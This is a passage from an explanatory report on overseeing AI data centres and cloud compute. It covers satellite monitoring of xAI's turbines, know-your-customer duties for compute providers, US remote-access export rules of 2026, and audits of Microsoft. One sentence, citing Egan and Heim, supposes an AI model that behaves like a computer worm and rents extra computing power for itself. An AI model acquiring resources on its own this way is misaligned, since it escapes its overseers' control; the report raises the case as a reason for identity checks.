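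The number of turbines mattered legally because the federal Clean Air Act requires large polluters to get a permit before they build. According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, county officials maintained that xAI's turbines did not need one, despite longstanding US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy. In July the county permitted 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) said a satellite image from the day before the announcement showed at least 24 still on the site. E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines* reports that campaigners appealed against the permit.

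The images may have pushed the county to act, but they weren't the only pressure. Hundreds of people attended the county's public hearing on xAI's permit the day after the thermal flight.

Events at xAI's next site suggest that clear images are not enough to hold the owner to account. The company put more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power Colossus 2. On 15 January 2026 the EPA clarified that such turbines need permits. DroneXL (2026) reports that thermal footage taken nearly two weeks later showed at least 15 of them running. The EPA referred questions to Mississippi, whose regulator considers the turbines portable equipment and exempt from state permits.

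Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, then sued xAI over 27 turbines. A month later, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop the pollution and alleged that xAI had added more turbines. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so these are one side's claims. The footage can't resolve the main dispute with Mississippi's regulator, which is over what the law requires. It is more useful in a lawsuit, where a judge can order the company to stop.

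### What remains hidden

Images of a data centre's exterior cannot show who rents the servers inside. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha campus, even though both belong to the same parent company. Microsoft leased a large site in Amsterdam, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*, and the lease did not require any change to the outside of the building. Images also cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

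**Water.** Cooling towers suggest that a site evaporates water, but they don't show how much, which depends on the weather and the workload. The permit figure for Omaha, 144,480 gallons a minute, is the flow through the towers. Most of that water recirculates, and only a small part is lost. If the towers ran all year, counting the full flow as consumption would give 76 billion gallons, about four times the direct water consumption of all US data centres combined.

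**Small and unusual sites.** Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of AI compute. The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious outside fans, yet one building can contain tens of thousands of AI chips. In a shared building, the cooling serves all the tenants, so it cannot be used to tell how much any one of them uses.

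### Do published locations help attackers?

A map of the world's largest AI data centres adds little to the danger that someone will attack one, because companies announce these sites, newspapers report on them and local governments publish the permits. A hostile state has its own satellites, and anyone else can buy the same images that researchers do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also argues that large sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is so big.

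The detail is a better reason for concern, because it could show a saboteur without technical training which equipment to damage. Epoch AI's method page includes a high-resolution image of Abilene with coloured outlines around the substations, cooling units and gas turbines. Publishing a site's total power without the labelled image would remove most of that help, but it would also stop other researchers from checking the equipment count. Epoch AI could share labelled images only with people who ask to verify its work. Keeping the locations secret as well would do much more to keep residents uninformed than to stop a capable attacker.

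### Replacing a report or checking one

Outside measurement can replace disclosure when what is being measured is large and visible and a rough answer is enough. A government can tell, without the owner's help, whether a campus exists, how quickly it is growing or how many turbines are running. Rough answers are also enough for tracking the growth of AI. At 3.3-fold growth a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1.4 is only three or four months ahead or behind.

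Outside estimates of energy use are mainly useful for catching large false reports. If Google reported 100 MW of computing power at Omaha, researchers would have good reason to object, based on the cooling towers. But they could not tell if it reported 200 MW when the true figure was 237 MW. The disclosure laws studied in other industries mostly changed behaviour by about 3–13%. A change that small would not be detectable in satellite images, so they could not show whether a data centre reporting law had worked. The images provide almost no check on what companies report about their customers and water use.

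The method also depends on disclosure that governments already require. Where local authorities do not put permits online, Epoch AI knows much less about what a company plans to build. In the Netherlands, the province of Noord-Holland refused to give journalists an overview of planned data centres, so Van Veen and von Witzleben had to assemble a list of 26 projects from permits, satellite images, company announcements and records requests. Gore-Langton (2026) writes in *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* that reporters who spent a year requesting data from all 27 EU countries and the Commission were mostly refused.

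Much better data often exists already. The Dutch climate minister told parliament that grid operators know how much electricity each data centre uses, but the government treats the figures as commercially sensitive and gives them only to the authorities that enforce energy-saving rules. The national statistics office (CBS) uses grid operators' records to publish a total. Its *Datacenters verbruiken 5,0 procent van de elektriciteit* (2026) puts the figure at 5.66 TWh for 2025. Publishing a yearly figure for each site from the same records would give residents more information about energy use than any satellite could.

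## Checks by cloud providers on their customers

A cloud provider knows who rents its servers, which satellite images of a data centre cannot show, and it also knows how many chips each customer has and how long they run. Some researchers want governments to require cloud providers to identify their largest customers, record how much computing those customers use and cut off any who break the law. A provider would then be accountable to the state for some of what other companies do on its machines.

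Governments already give private companies duties like these. Airlines have to verify who their passengers are and refuse to carry some of them, and banks have to report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses these precedents to argue for similar duties on compute providers. Its main reason is that governments otherwise depend on what AI developers report about themselves, which may be unreliable.

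### Four roles for a compute provider

| Role | What the provider would do | What a government could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect servers and customers' models from theft and attack | A shared minimum standard of security |
| Record keeper | Keep general records of each customer's use of computing | A way to trace an incident back to a real company |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is and some facts about its work | A second count to compare with the developer's own report |
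| Enforcer | Restrict or refuse computing to customers who break the rules | A quick way to stop a project |

A cloud provider already does much of the security and record-keeping work, because customers pay it to keep their data safe and it needs records to bill them. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government separately. A provider could keep its records private until an official had legal grounds to ask for them.

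A provider acting as a verifier would have to check on a customer whose business it wants to keep. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a report that stopped a customer's project could cost the provider both revenue and some of the value of its investment. The auditors in Gujarat were in a similar position when factories chose and paid them. A regulator could re-check a random sample of the providers' records, as was done in Gujarat.

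Enforcement carries the most risk for customers. A developer cut off from its servers by mistake could lose months of work, and one that serves the public could lose its business. A provider that can be penalised for serving a bad customer but not for refusing a good one will refuse too many good ones. Providers already cut customers off under their own terms of service. In 2025, Microsoft did this to an Israeli military unit, ending its access to some Azure cloud services. A law could improve on this by giving customers notice, reasons and a right of appeal.

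### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

Every provider has billing information and some basic technical data about how its hardware runs. Heim and colleagues argue that these records are probably enough to establish what kind of work a large job is doing and how much compute it has used.

A large training run typically keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy at a steady rate for weeks. When a finished model answers users' questions, the chips usually work in smaller groups and the load rises and falls with the time of day. A provider can see these patterns in power use and network traffic without opening a customer's files.

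The two patterns can overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so part of its training looks like ordinary use. A customer could also try to disguise its work, and Heim and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to make checks resist such evasion.

A provider can't tell what data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research. For now, a provider could tell a regulator that a customer is probably training a very large model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

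The amount of compute a customer uses is easier to establish. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers bill by the chip-hour, and anyone can convert chip-hours into a number of operations.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The bill would cover 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in training. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is:

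10,000 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is about three times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which the customer would pass on the thirtieth day. It is less than a third of the former US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which would take about 293 days to reach.

The provider may not know that the chips averaged 40% of full speed, but it can still infer some things from the bill. At full speed the chips would have done 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the customer must have stayed below the US threshold. It must also have passed the EU threshold, unless the chips averaged less than 13% of full speed. Both conclusions assume 16-bit arithmetic. H100s can do about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format, which would raise the maximum to 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above the US threshold, so the provider might have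 to ask which format the customer used.

It would also have to ask what the computing was for, because the same bill could come from one large training run or a hundred small experiments. Final training runs can be a small part of a developer's compute, as the estimate for OpenAI showed, so a customer's total compute can be far above a threshold even if none of its models exceeds it.

### How private the records are

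Counting chip-hours is much less intrusive than reading a customer's files, and providers already do it. Egan and Heim conclude that limits on cloud access need not sacrifice privacy. Their conclusion holds for the counting itself, but less well for what happens to the data afterwards. A rival could infer from a sudden jump in a company's computing that a new model is coming, and a government could misuse the customers' names in the way Scott's argument implies.

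Heim and colleagues mention, as one precedent, that some countries have required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' activity. Governments should be cautious here, because the EU's highest court struck down such a law in 2014 for interfering too much with private life. That law covered almost everyone who used a phone. Applying the rules only to customers who use thousands of chips would avoid such broad coverage, and would protect privacy better than any promise about how officials will use the records. Limits on how long providers keep the records would also help.

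Egan and Heim give another reason for checking identities. An AI model that behaved like a computer worm might try to rent more computing power for itself, which would be harder if providers dealt only with real legal entities.

### Gaps in the count

When a customer splits its work between cloud providers, each provider sees only part of it. Egan and Heim recommend that providers cooperate with one another and with the government, and that officials publish guidance on what providers may share under competition law. It would be safer for each provider to report separately to an agency that adds up the figures, because competitors that compare customer lists could use them to divide the market among themselves. The agency would need reports on customers well below the legal threshold, so it would have to collect information about more companies.

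A developer that owns its data centres has no outside cloud provider to check it. This is a large gap, since Google and Meta, two of the biggest owners of AI chips, train their leading models on their own machines. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover internal use, so that a company couldn't avoid them by saying it isn't a customer. But the company would then be keeping records on itself, and the scheme was supposed to fix the unreliability of self-reporting. Internal records therefore need to be checked by an outside auditor, or at least compared with the site's electricity use.

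Thresholds also go out of date. The compute used for training grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023, when Egan and Heim proposed that officials revise the threshold regularly. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary projects cross a fixed threshold. The threshold can also miss models it would once have caught, because developers learn to get the same result with less compute. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take only 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> three years later. Lowering the threshold to catch it would also bring in many harmless projects.

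Compute therefore works best as a first filter. Officials can use it to decide which few companies to question, but somebody still has to examine the models. Egan and Heim also left out the computing used to run finished models, although a company could do harm by running a dangerous model that somebody else had trained.

### The American proposals of 2023 and 2024

US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but they did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In 2023, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before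 renting out advanced AI chips.

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned US support for Chinese use of controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban. They argued that rentals are easier to control than sales, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access, while an exporter cannot take back a chip once it is in China. A ban might also push Chinese companies to develop their own chips or rent from somebody else. They proposed requiring providers to run know-your-customer checks above a compute threshold, report high-risk customers to the government, and refuse large amounts of computing to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

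President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted part of this idea. It required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and companies to report any cluster that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. It also directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the checks to American customers, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from one of them.

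In January 2024 the department proposed rules for foreign customers. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. The identity check had no exemption for small providers, so a small company renting out web servers would have had the same basic duty as Amazon. The objection about cost is strongest here, because most of the customers checked could never have trained a large model. Evidence from banking also suggests that checking every customer is expensive and that nobody knows how much crime it prevents. The department had not finalised the rules when Biden left office.

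In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered American customers. Operators of very large clusters would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and ask about the customer's plans. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mostly because of the duties it would have placed on AI developers.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting of large training runs and clusters. The plan to identify foreign customers kept part of its legal basis, because it also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

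### Export rules take over

Customer checks remained mainly as conditions on chip sales. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, put the rule into effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Some buyers would have had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside 18 approved countries and territories, and JD Supra notes that transfers included renting out access to the chips. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

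In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that officials would now judge applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presume refusal as before. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the company that receives the chips to run rigorous know-your-customer checks so that unauthorised users can't use the chips remotely. Exporters must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of intended remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The United States therefore relies on Chinese data centres to check their own customers, and American officials will find those checks hard to verify.

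Chinese companies could still use advanced chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever its office is, as Greenberg Traurig explains in a note on guidance that the bureau issued in May 2026. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian cloud provider.

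The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by extending export control law to remote access. It had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate when *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) discussed it on 12 November 2026. A week later, the government acted without waiting for Congress.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the new rule. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it instead of the bureau, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

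Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide each application case by case. The licence is for moving chips, so the rule restricts remote access only indirectly, though some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe it as treating remote access as an export.

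If a data centre begins to supply that much computing to a Chinese customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The government can make that threat because these companies will want more American chips.

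**The limit.** The rule applies above 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

As chips get faster, a customer needs fewer of them to reach the limit. If chips were four times as fast, about 190 would be enough.

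If a site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, as Epoch AI estimates, 758 H100s need roughly 1 megawatt. Crusoe's first announced data centre in Abilene was about 200 times larger. At 40% of full speed, these chips would take just over a year to do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The reporting threshold for clusters in Biden's order was about 130 times higher than this limit.

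Providers must add up the computing power that such customers can reach at one data centre or across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating these customers' computing from the rest. That would help them comply, but could also let a provider keep each group of machines just under the limit.

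Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns any part of them, directly or indirectly. This is harder than checking a name and address, because a customer might be a Singapore company owned by a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a Chinese group. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very probable, so a provider can't protect itself by refusing to investigate.

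Small providers have some protection, because a provider with fewer than 758 H100s and no linked sites is too small to exceed the limit. The cost of checking a customer at the limit should also be tolerable. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, 758 of them bring in about $16.6 million a year, and a $50,000 investigation would cost 0.3% of that. The cost is higher for a provider that has to investigate twenty potential customers to win one contract.

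The government will learn about individual customers mainly from licence applications. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The public learns nothing from any of this about who uses a data centre.

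**Recommendation systems.** Chinese companies may still rent unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The bureau considers these systems harmless to national security. But they can run on the same chips as a language model, so somebody has to confirm what the customer is doing. Power and network records might help distinguish training from ordinary use, but they would probably be less useful for telling one kind of model from another, so providers may have to rely on what customers tell them.

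### Early effects and remaining loopholes

Companies have already reacted to the rule, which has been in force for just over two weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report by Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators that had signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put related loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, which published *No Red Flags*, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled.

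It isn't clear from these reports whether checks on customers work. Shipments probably stopped more because of the new licences for the five countries than because of the checks, and a bank can suspend a loan even if nobody has identified any tenants. Officials will be able to test the checks better after 17 February, when they can compare the licence applications with what they know about Chinese customers abroad.

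The legality of past rentals may also be disputed. The Commerce Department had told companies for years that renting out computing was not an export. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. The rule already applies, but companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because the export rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the country. The customer-identification rule that Biden's Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have covered a foreign company renting from an American provider there. The Remote Access Security Act might also cover such a company, because it would not depend on where the chips had been sent.

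Smuggling is a separate problem, because checks on cloud customers in Malaysia will not find chips that have already left for China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. They rely partly on trade statistics, in which China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. The researchers infer from high average prices that many of the servers contained AI chips, which is plausible but does not give a reliable total.

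### Export control and oversight of dangerous AI

Egan and Heim hoped that one scheme could both enforce export controls and help governments manage the dangers of advanced AI. The American rules now serve mostly to enforce export controls, which requires different information from managing those dangers.

| | Export control | Oversight of dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers matter | Those with a parent in certain countries | Those building the most capable models, anywhere |
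| What officials measure | Computing available at one time | Total compute used to train a model |
| Threshold | 12 million points, or about 758 H100s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the EU; 10<sup>26</sup> in the former US order |
| Usual consequence | A refused licence or no more chips | Duties to test, report and secure the model |

A Chinese bank that rented 800 H100s in Singapore to detect fraud would trigger the November rule, but an American company could rent 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model without triggering it. Both results make sense if the purpose is to limit what Chinese companies can do with American technology, but they also mean that the rule is not a safety measure for AI in general.

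A provider that has learned to trace the owners of its Chinese customers could do the same for all its large customers. However, the November limit counts the chips a customer can access, so it would have to be changed to measure how much computing those chips do. Officials would also need staff who can judge what a large training run is for, and an export licensing office may not have them.

The EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on advanced AI both use compute thresholds, but they put the duties on developers. Cloud providers could give regulators a second figure to check against the one a developer reports. For example, a developer that reported 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to explain a bill for 21.6 million H100-hours. It might have a good explanation, such as many small experiments, but without the bill the regulator would not know to ask for one.

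Strict export control can also reduce what governments know about foreign AI projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more models at home and use foreign data centres mainly to run them. American providers could then no longer observe that training, as Egan and Heim warned in their argument against a ban. The United States may reasonably accept knowing less in order to slow its rival, but this would make an international agreement on dangerous AI harder to check. Heim and colleagues say that many countries would need to adopt their scheme to keep developers from moving to countries without checks.

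### Nvidia as a gatekeeper

Nvidia has reportedly demanded customer lists from neoclouds. An exporter's duties depend on what it knows about where its chips are going, so Nvidia has an obvious reason to want them. But a neocloud that refuses could have to wait longer for chips, so Nvidia, a private company, would in effect be deciding who may rent computing.

Nvidia's interests also differ from the public's. It has invested in several neoclouds, including CoreWeave, that would find a rival's customer list valuable. It could reward neoclouds whose customers use its newest products, or refuse one over a commercial dispute and claim the reason was compliance. A customer that lost its computing this way would have no right to an explanation or an appeal, and might never learn who had made the decision. Nvidia would be holding the neocloud accountable, by Bovens's definition, without having to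 answer to anyone for how it used that power.

Governments encourage this when they punish suppliers for what their customers do but leave the suppliers to work out how to check them. A neocloud can show Nvidia that it follows the rule without naming its customers. It could supply a certificate from an independent auditor that no customer with a Chinese parent company exceeds the limit, and reserve its customer list for the Commerce Department.

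## Audits and investigations of the large cloud providers

Most customers of a large cloud provider never inspect it. They rely on a report or certificate from an auditor hired by the provider. Outsiders occasionally investigate after a serious failure, and two such investigations of Microsoft show what routine audits and a company's own reviews can miss.

### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

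ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. A certification body checks that a company has a system for finding risks and choosing controls, issues a three-year certificate and returns each year for a smaller audit. FedRAMP is the US government's approval programme for the cloud services that federal agencies use.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The provider | The provider | The provider proposes the system's boundary; the government sets the minimum controls |
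| Who pays the assessor | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Who may read the result | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Anyone may see the certificate, but rarely the audit report | Federal agencies; the public sees a list of approved services |

A neocloud that leases its building can exclude the landlord's guards and locks from its SOC 2 report, provided the report discloses the exclusion. So on a campus like Abilene, a customer might need reports from two or three companies to cover one server.

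In all three schemes, the provider chooses and pays the assessor. This is the same conflict of interest that led auditors in Gujarat to pass polluting factories. FedRAMP reduces the conflict somewhat because government officials review the assessor's work before approving a service.

Even an honest auditor checks only a sample. Suppose a provider should close an employee's account on the day the employee leaves, but fails 2% of the time. An auditor who checks 25 departures has a 0.98<sup>25</sup> = 60% chance of finding no failures. Checking 100 would cut that to 13%. A customer can read how many cases the auditor tested but can't ask the auditor to test more.

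Customers also can't easily find out about a weakness that the criteria don't cover. Microsoft's cloud email service had all three assurances in 2023, when hackers used a seven-year-old key to get into it.

### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone logs in to a cloud email account, the provider's identity system issues a token that the mail server checks before opening the mailbox. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens.

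In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The main account of the breach is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a government panel that investigated serious cyber incidents. Eight federal officials and four people from companies and nonprofits worked on this review. Twenty organisations, including Microsoft, its competitors and victims of the breach, voluntarily gave them evidence.

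The Board found a series of avoidable errors:

- **An old key still worked.** Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, stopped doing so that year after a large outage, and had not finished building an automatic system. Nothing warned staff that a key was too old.
- **The key opened the wrong accounts.** It should have worked only for consumer email, but a software flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too.
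- **The servers accepted passes that Microsoft had never issued.** They checked the signature but kept no record of genuine tokens to compare it with. Google told the Board that it records as many of its tokens as possible in a database, which would expose a forgery.

The Board concluded that the breach "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that government security rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens, which helps explain how a service with these faults could pass its audits.

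The Board's findings about Microsoft are strong because the company supplied much of the evidence against itself. The comparison with Microsoft's competitors is weaker because the Board cites meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle for its descriptions of their systems, and companies discussing a rival's failure with investigators have a strong incentive to describe their own practices favourably.

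### How a customer found the breach

The State Department discovered the intrusion. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual entries in a log of who had opened each mailbox. The alert went off on 16 June 2023, and the department contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft took another ten days to realise that somebody was forging tokens.

The analysts could read that log only because the department had bought a more expensive licence, which the Commerce Department had not. Microsoft switched the log on after the breach but had not collected the earlier entries, so officials could not examine for themselves what the hackers had already done. Microsoft first told them the theft happened on 21 June, but later logs showed that the hackers first gained access on 6 June.

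A customer without the log could not check, but the log alone would not have been enough, since the Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail.

### The uncorrected blog post

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a post with what it called the results of its technical investigation. It said the key had probably leaked in a "crash dump", a snapshot that a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. In November it admitted to the Board that the post was inaccurate, but left it unchanged.

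The error mattered to customers because, if Microsoft didn't know how the hackers got the key, the same route might still be open. Microsoft had told the Board that the mistakes were "not material", and the Board disagreed. After repeated questions from the Board, Microsoft corrected the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the Board's report. It still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

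The Board could not compel anyone to give evidence, fine Microsoft or take away its contracts. It could only question the company and publish the answers. That was apparently enough to get Microsoft to correct the post, though the company had said in November that it intended to update it. Microsoft might have cooperated less if the US government had not been such a large customer.

### What Microsoft changed, and the end of the Board

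Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, replaced others, fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open business accounts and improved its monitoring. It also stopped charging extra for the mailbox log. In November 2023 it launched the Secure Future Initiative, a wider security programme. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, describes "significant effort" by Microsoft to fix old systems. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, as Rob Joyce sat on the Board and was head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency at the time. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate email, which suggests the weaknesses went beyond one key.

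The Board recommended that the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ask each major provider every year which of the recommended protections it used, and publish the answers along with any refusals. It also proposed holding special FedRAMP reviews after serious incidents and giving customers free access to logs showing who had opened their data.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board, which was then investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies. The Board had been the body best placed to check whether Microsoft had kept its promises. In March 2026 the Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank, was still urging Congress to re-establish it.

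### Intercepted calls on Azure

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, and on leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

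Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. All of these sources were anonymous, and the leaked documents are better evidence that the recordings were stored than of how the military used them.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds, but the recordings were allegedly on Microsoft's own servers.

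Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review, conducted by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

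Microsoft reached this result without opening any of the ministry's files. Smith said the company doesn't read customers' content in this type of investigation because it has promised them privacy. The reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

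A promise therefore kept Microsoft from looking, and the company has not claimed that it was technically unable to. The promise doesn't explain why the first review missed the evidence, since the second relied on Microsoft's own business records. The most likely reason is that the first reviewers were asking whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people, and nobody had yet told them to look for a store of phone calls in the Netherlands. Another possible reason, suggested by the reported findings of a parallel inquiry, is that staff in Israel had not told headquarters everything they knew.

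### What followed the cut-off

Microsoft disabled some subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, such as Office and Windows. The digital rights group EFF has criticised Microsoft for not naming the suspended services or releasing its full findings.

An Associated Press story on SecurityWeek went further than Microsoft did, stating that the review had found that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith wrote only that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's account. Storage invoices can show that a customer keeps an enormous amount of data in Amsterdam, but not that the data are phone calls.

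By then, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the Guardian's report, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions about this. If the plan went ahead, Microsoft's enforcement of its terms did not end the surveillance.

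In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left after an investigation by headquarters, and Microsoft France took over management of the subsidiary, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Several other managers reportedly left too. Globes reported that Microsoft had been asking whether its Israeli staff were open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of the company's systems.

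Microsoft closed the Covington review in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* is a few pages long and reports no new findings. In it, Microsoft promises closer checks before national security contracts, a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, regular policy reviews, more guidance for staff, and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel.

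The checks on new contracts could prevent some misuse. None of the five steps would let Microsoft or anyone else find out what an existing customer is storing, so detecting misuse would still depend on leaks.

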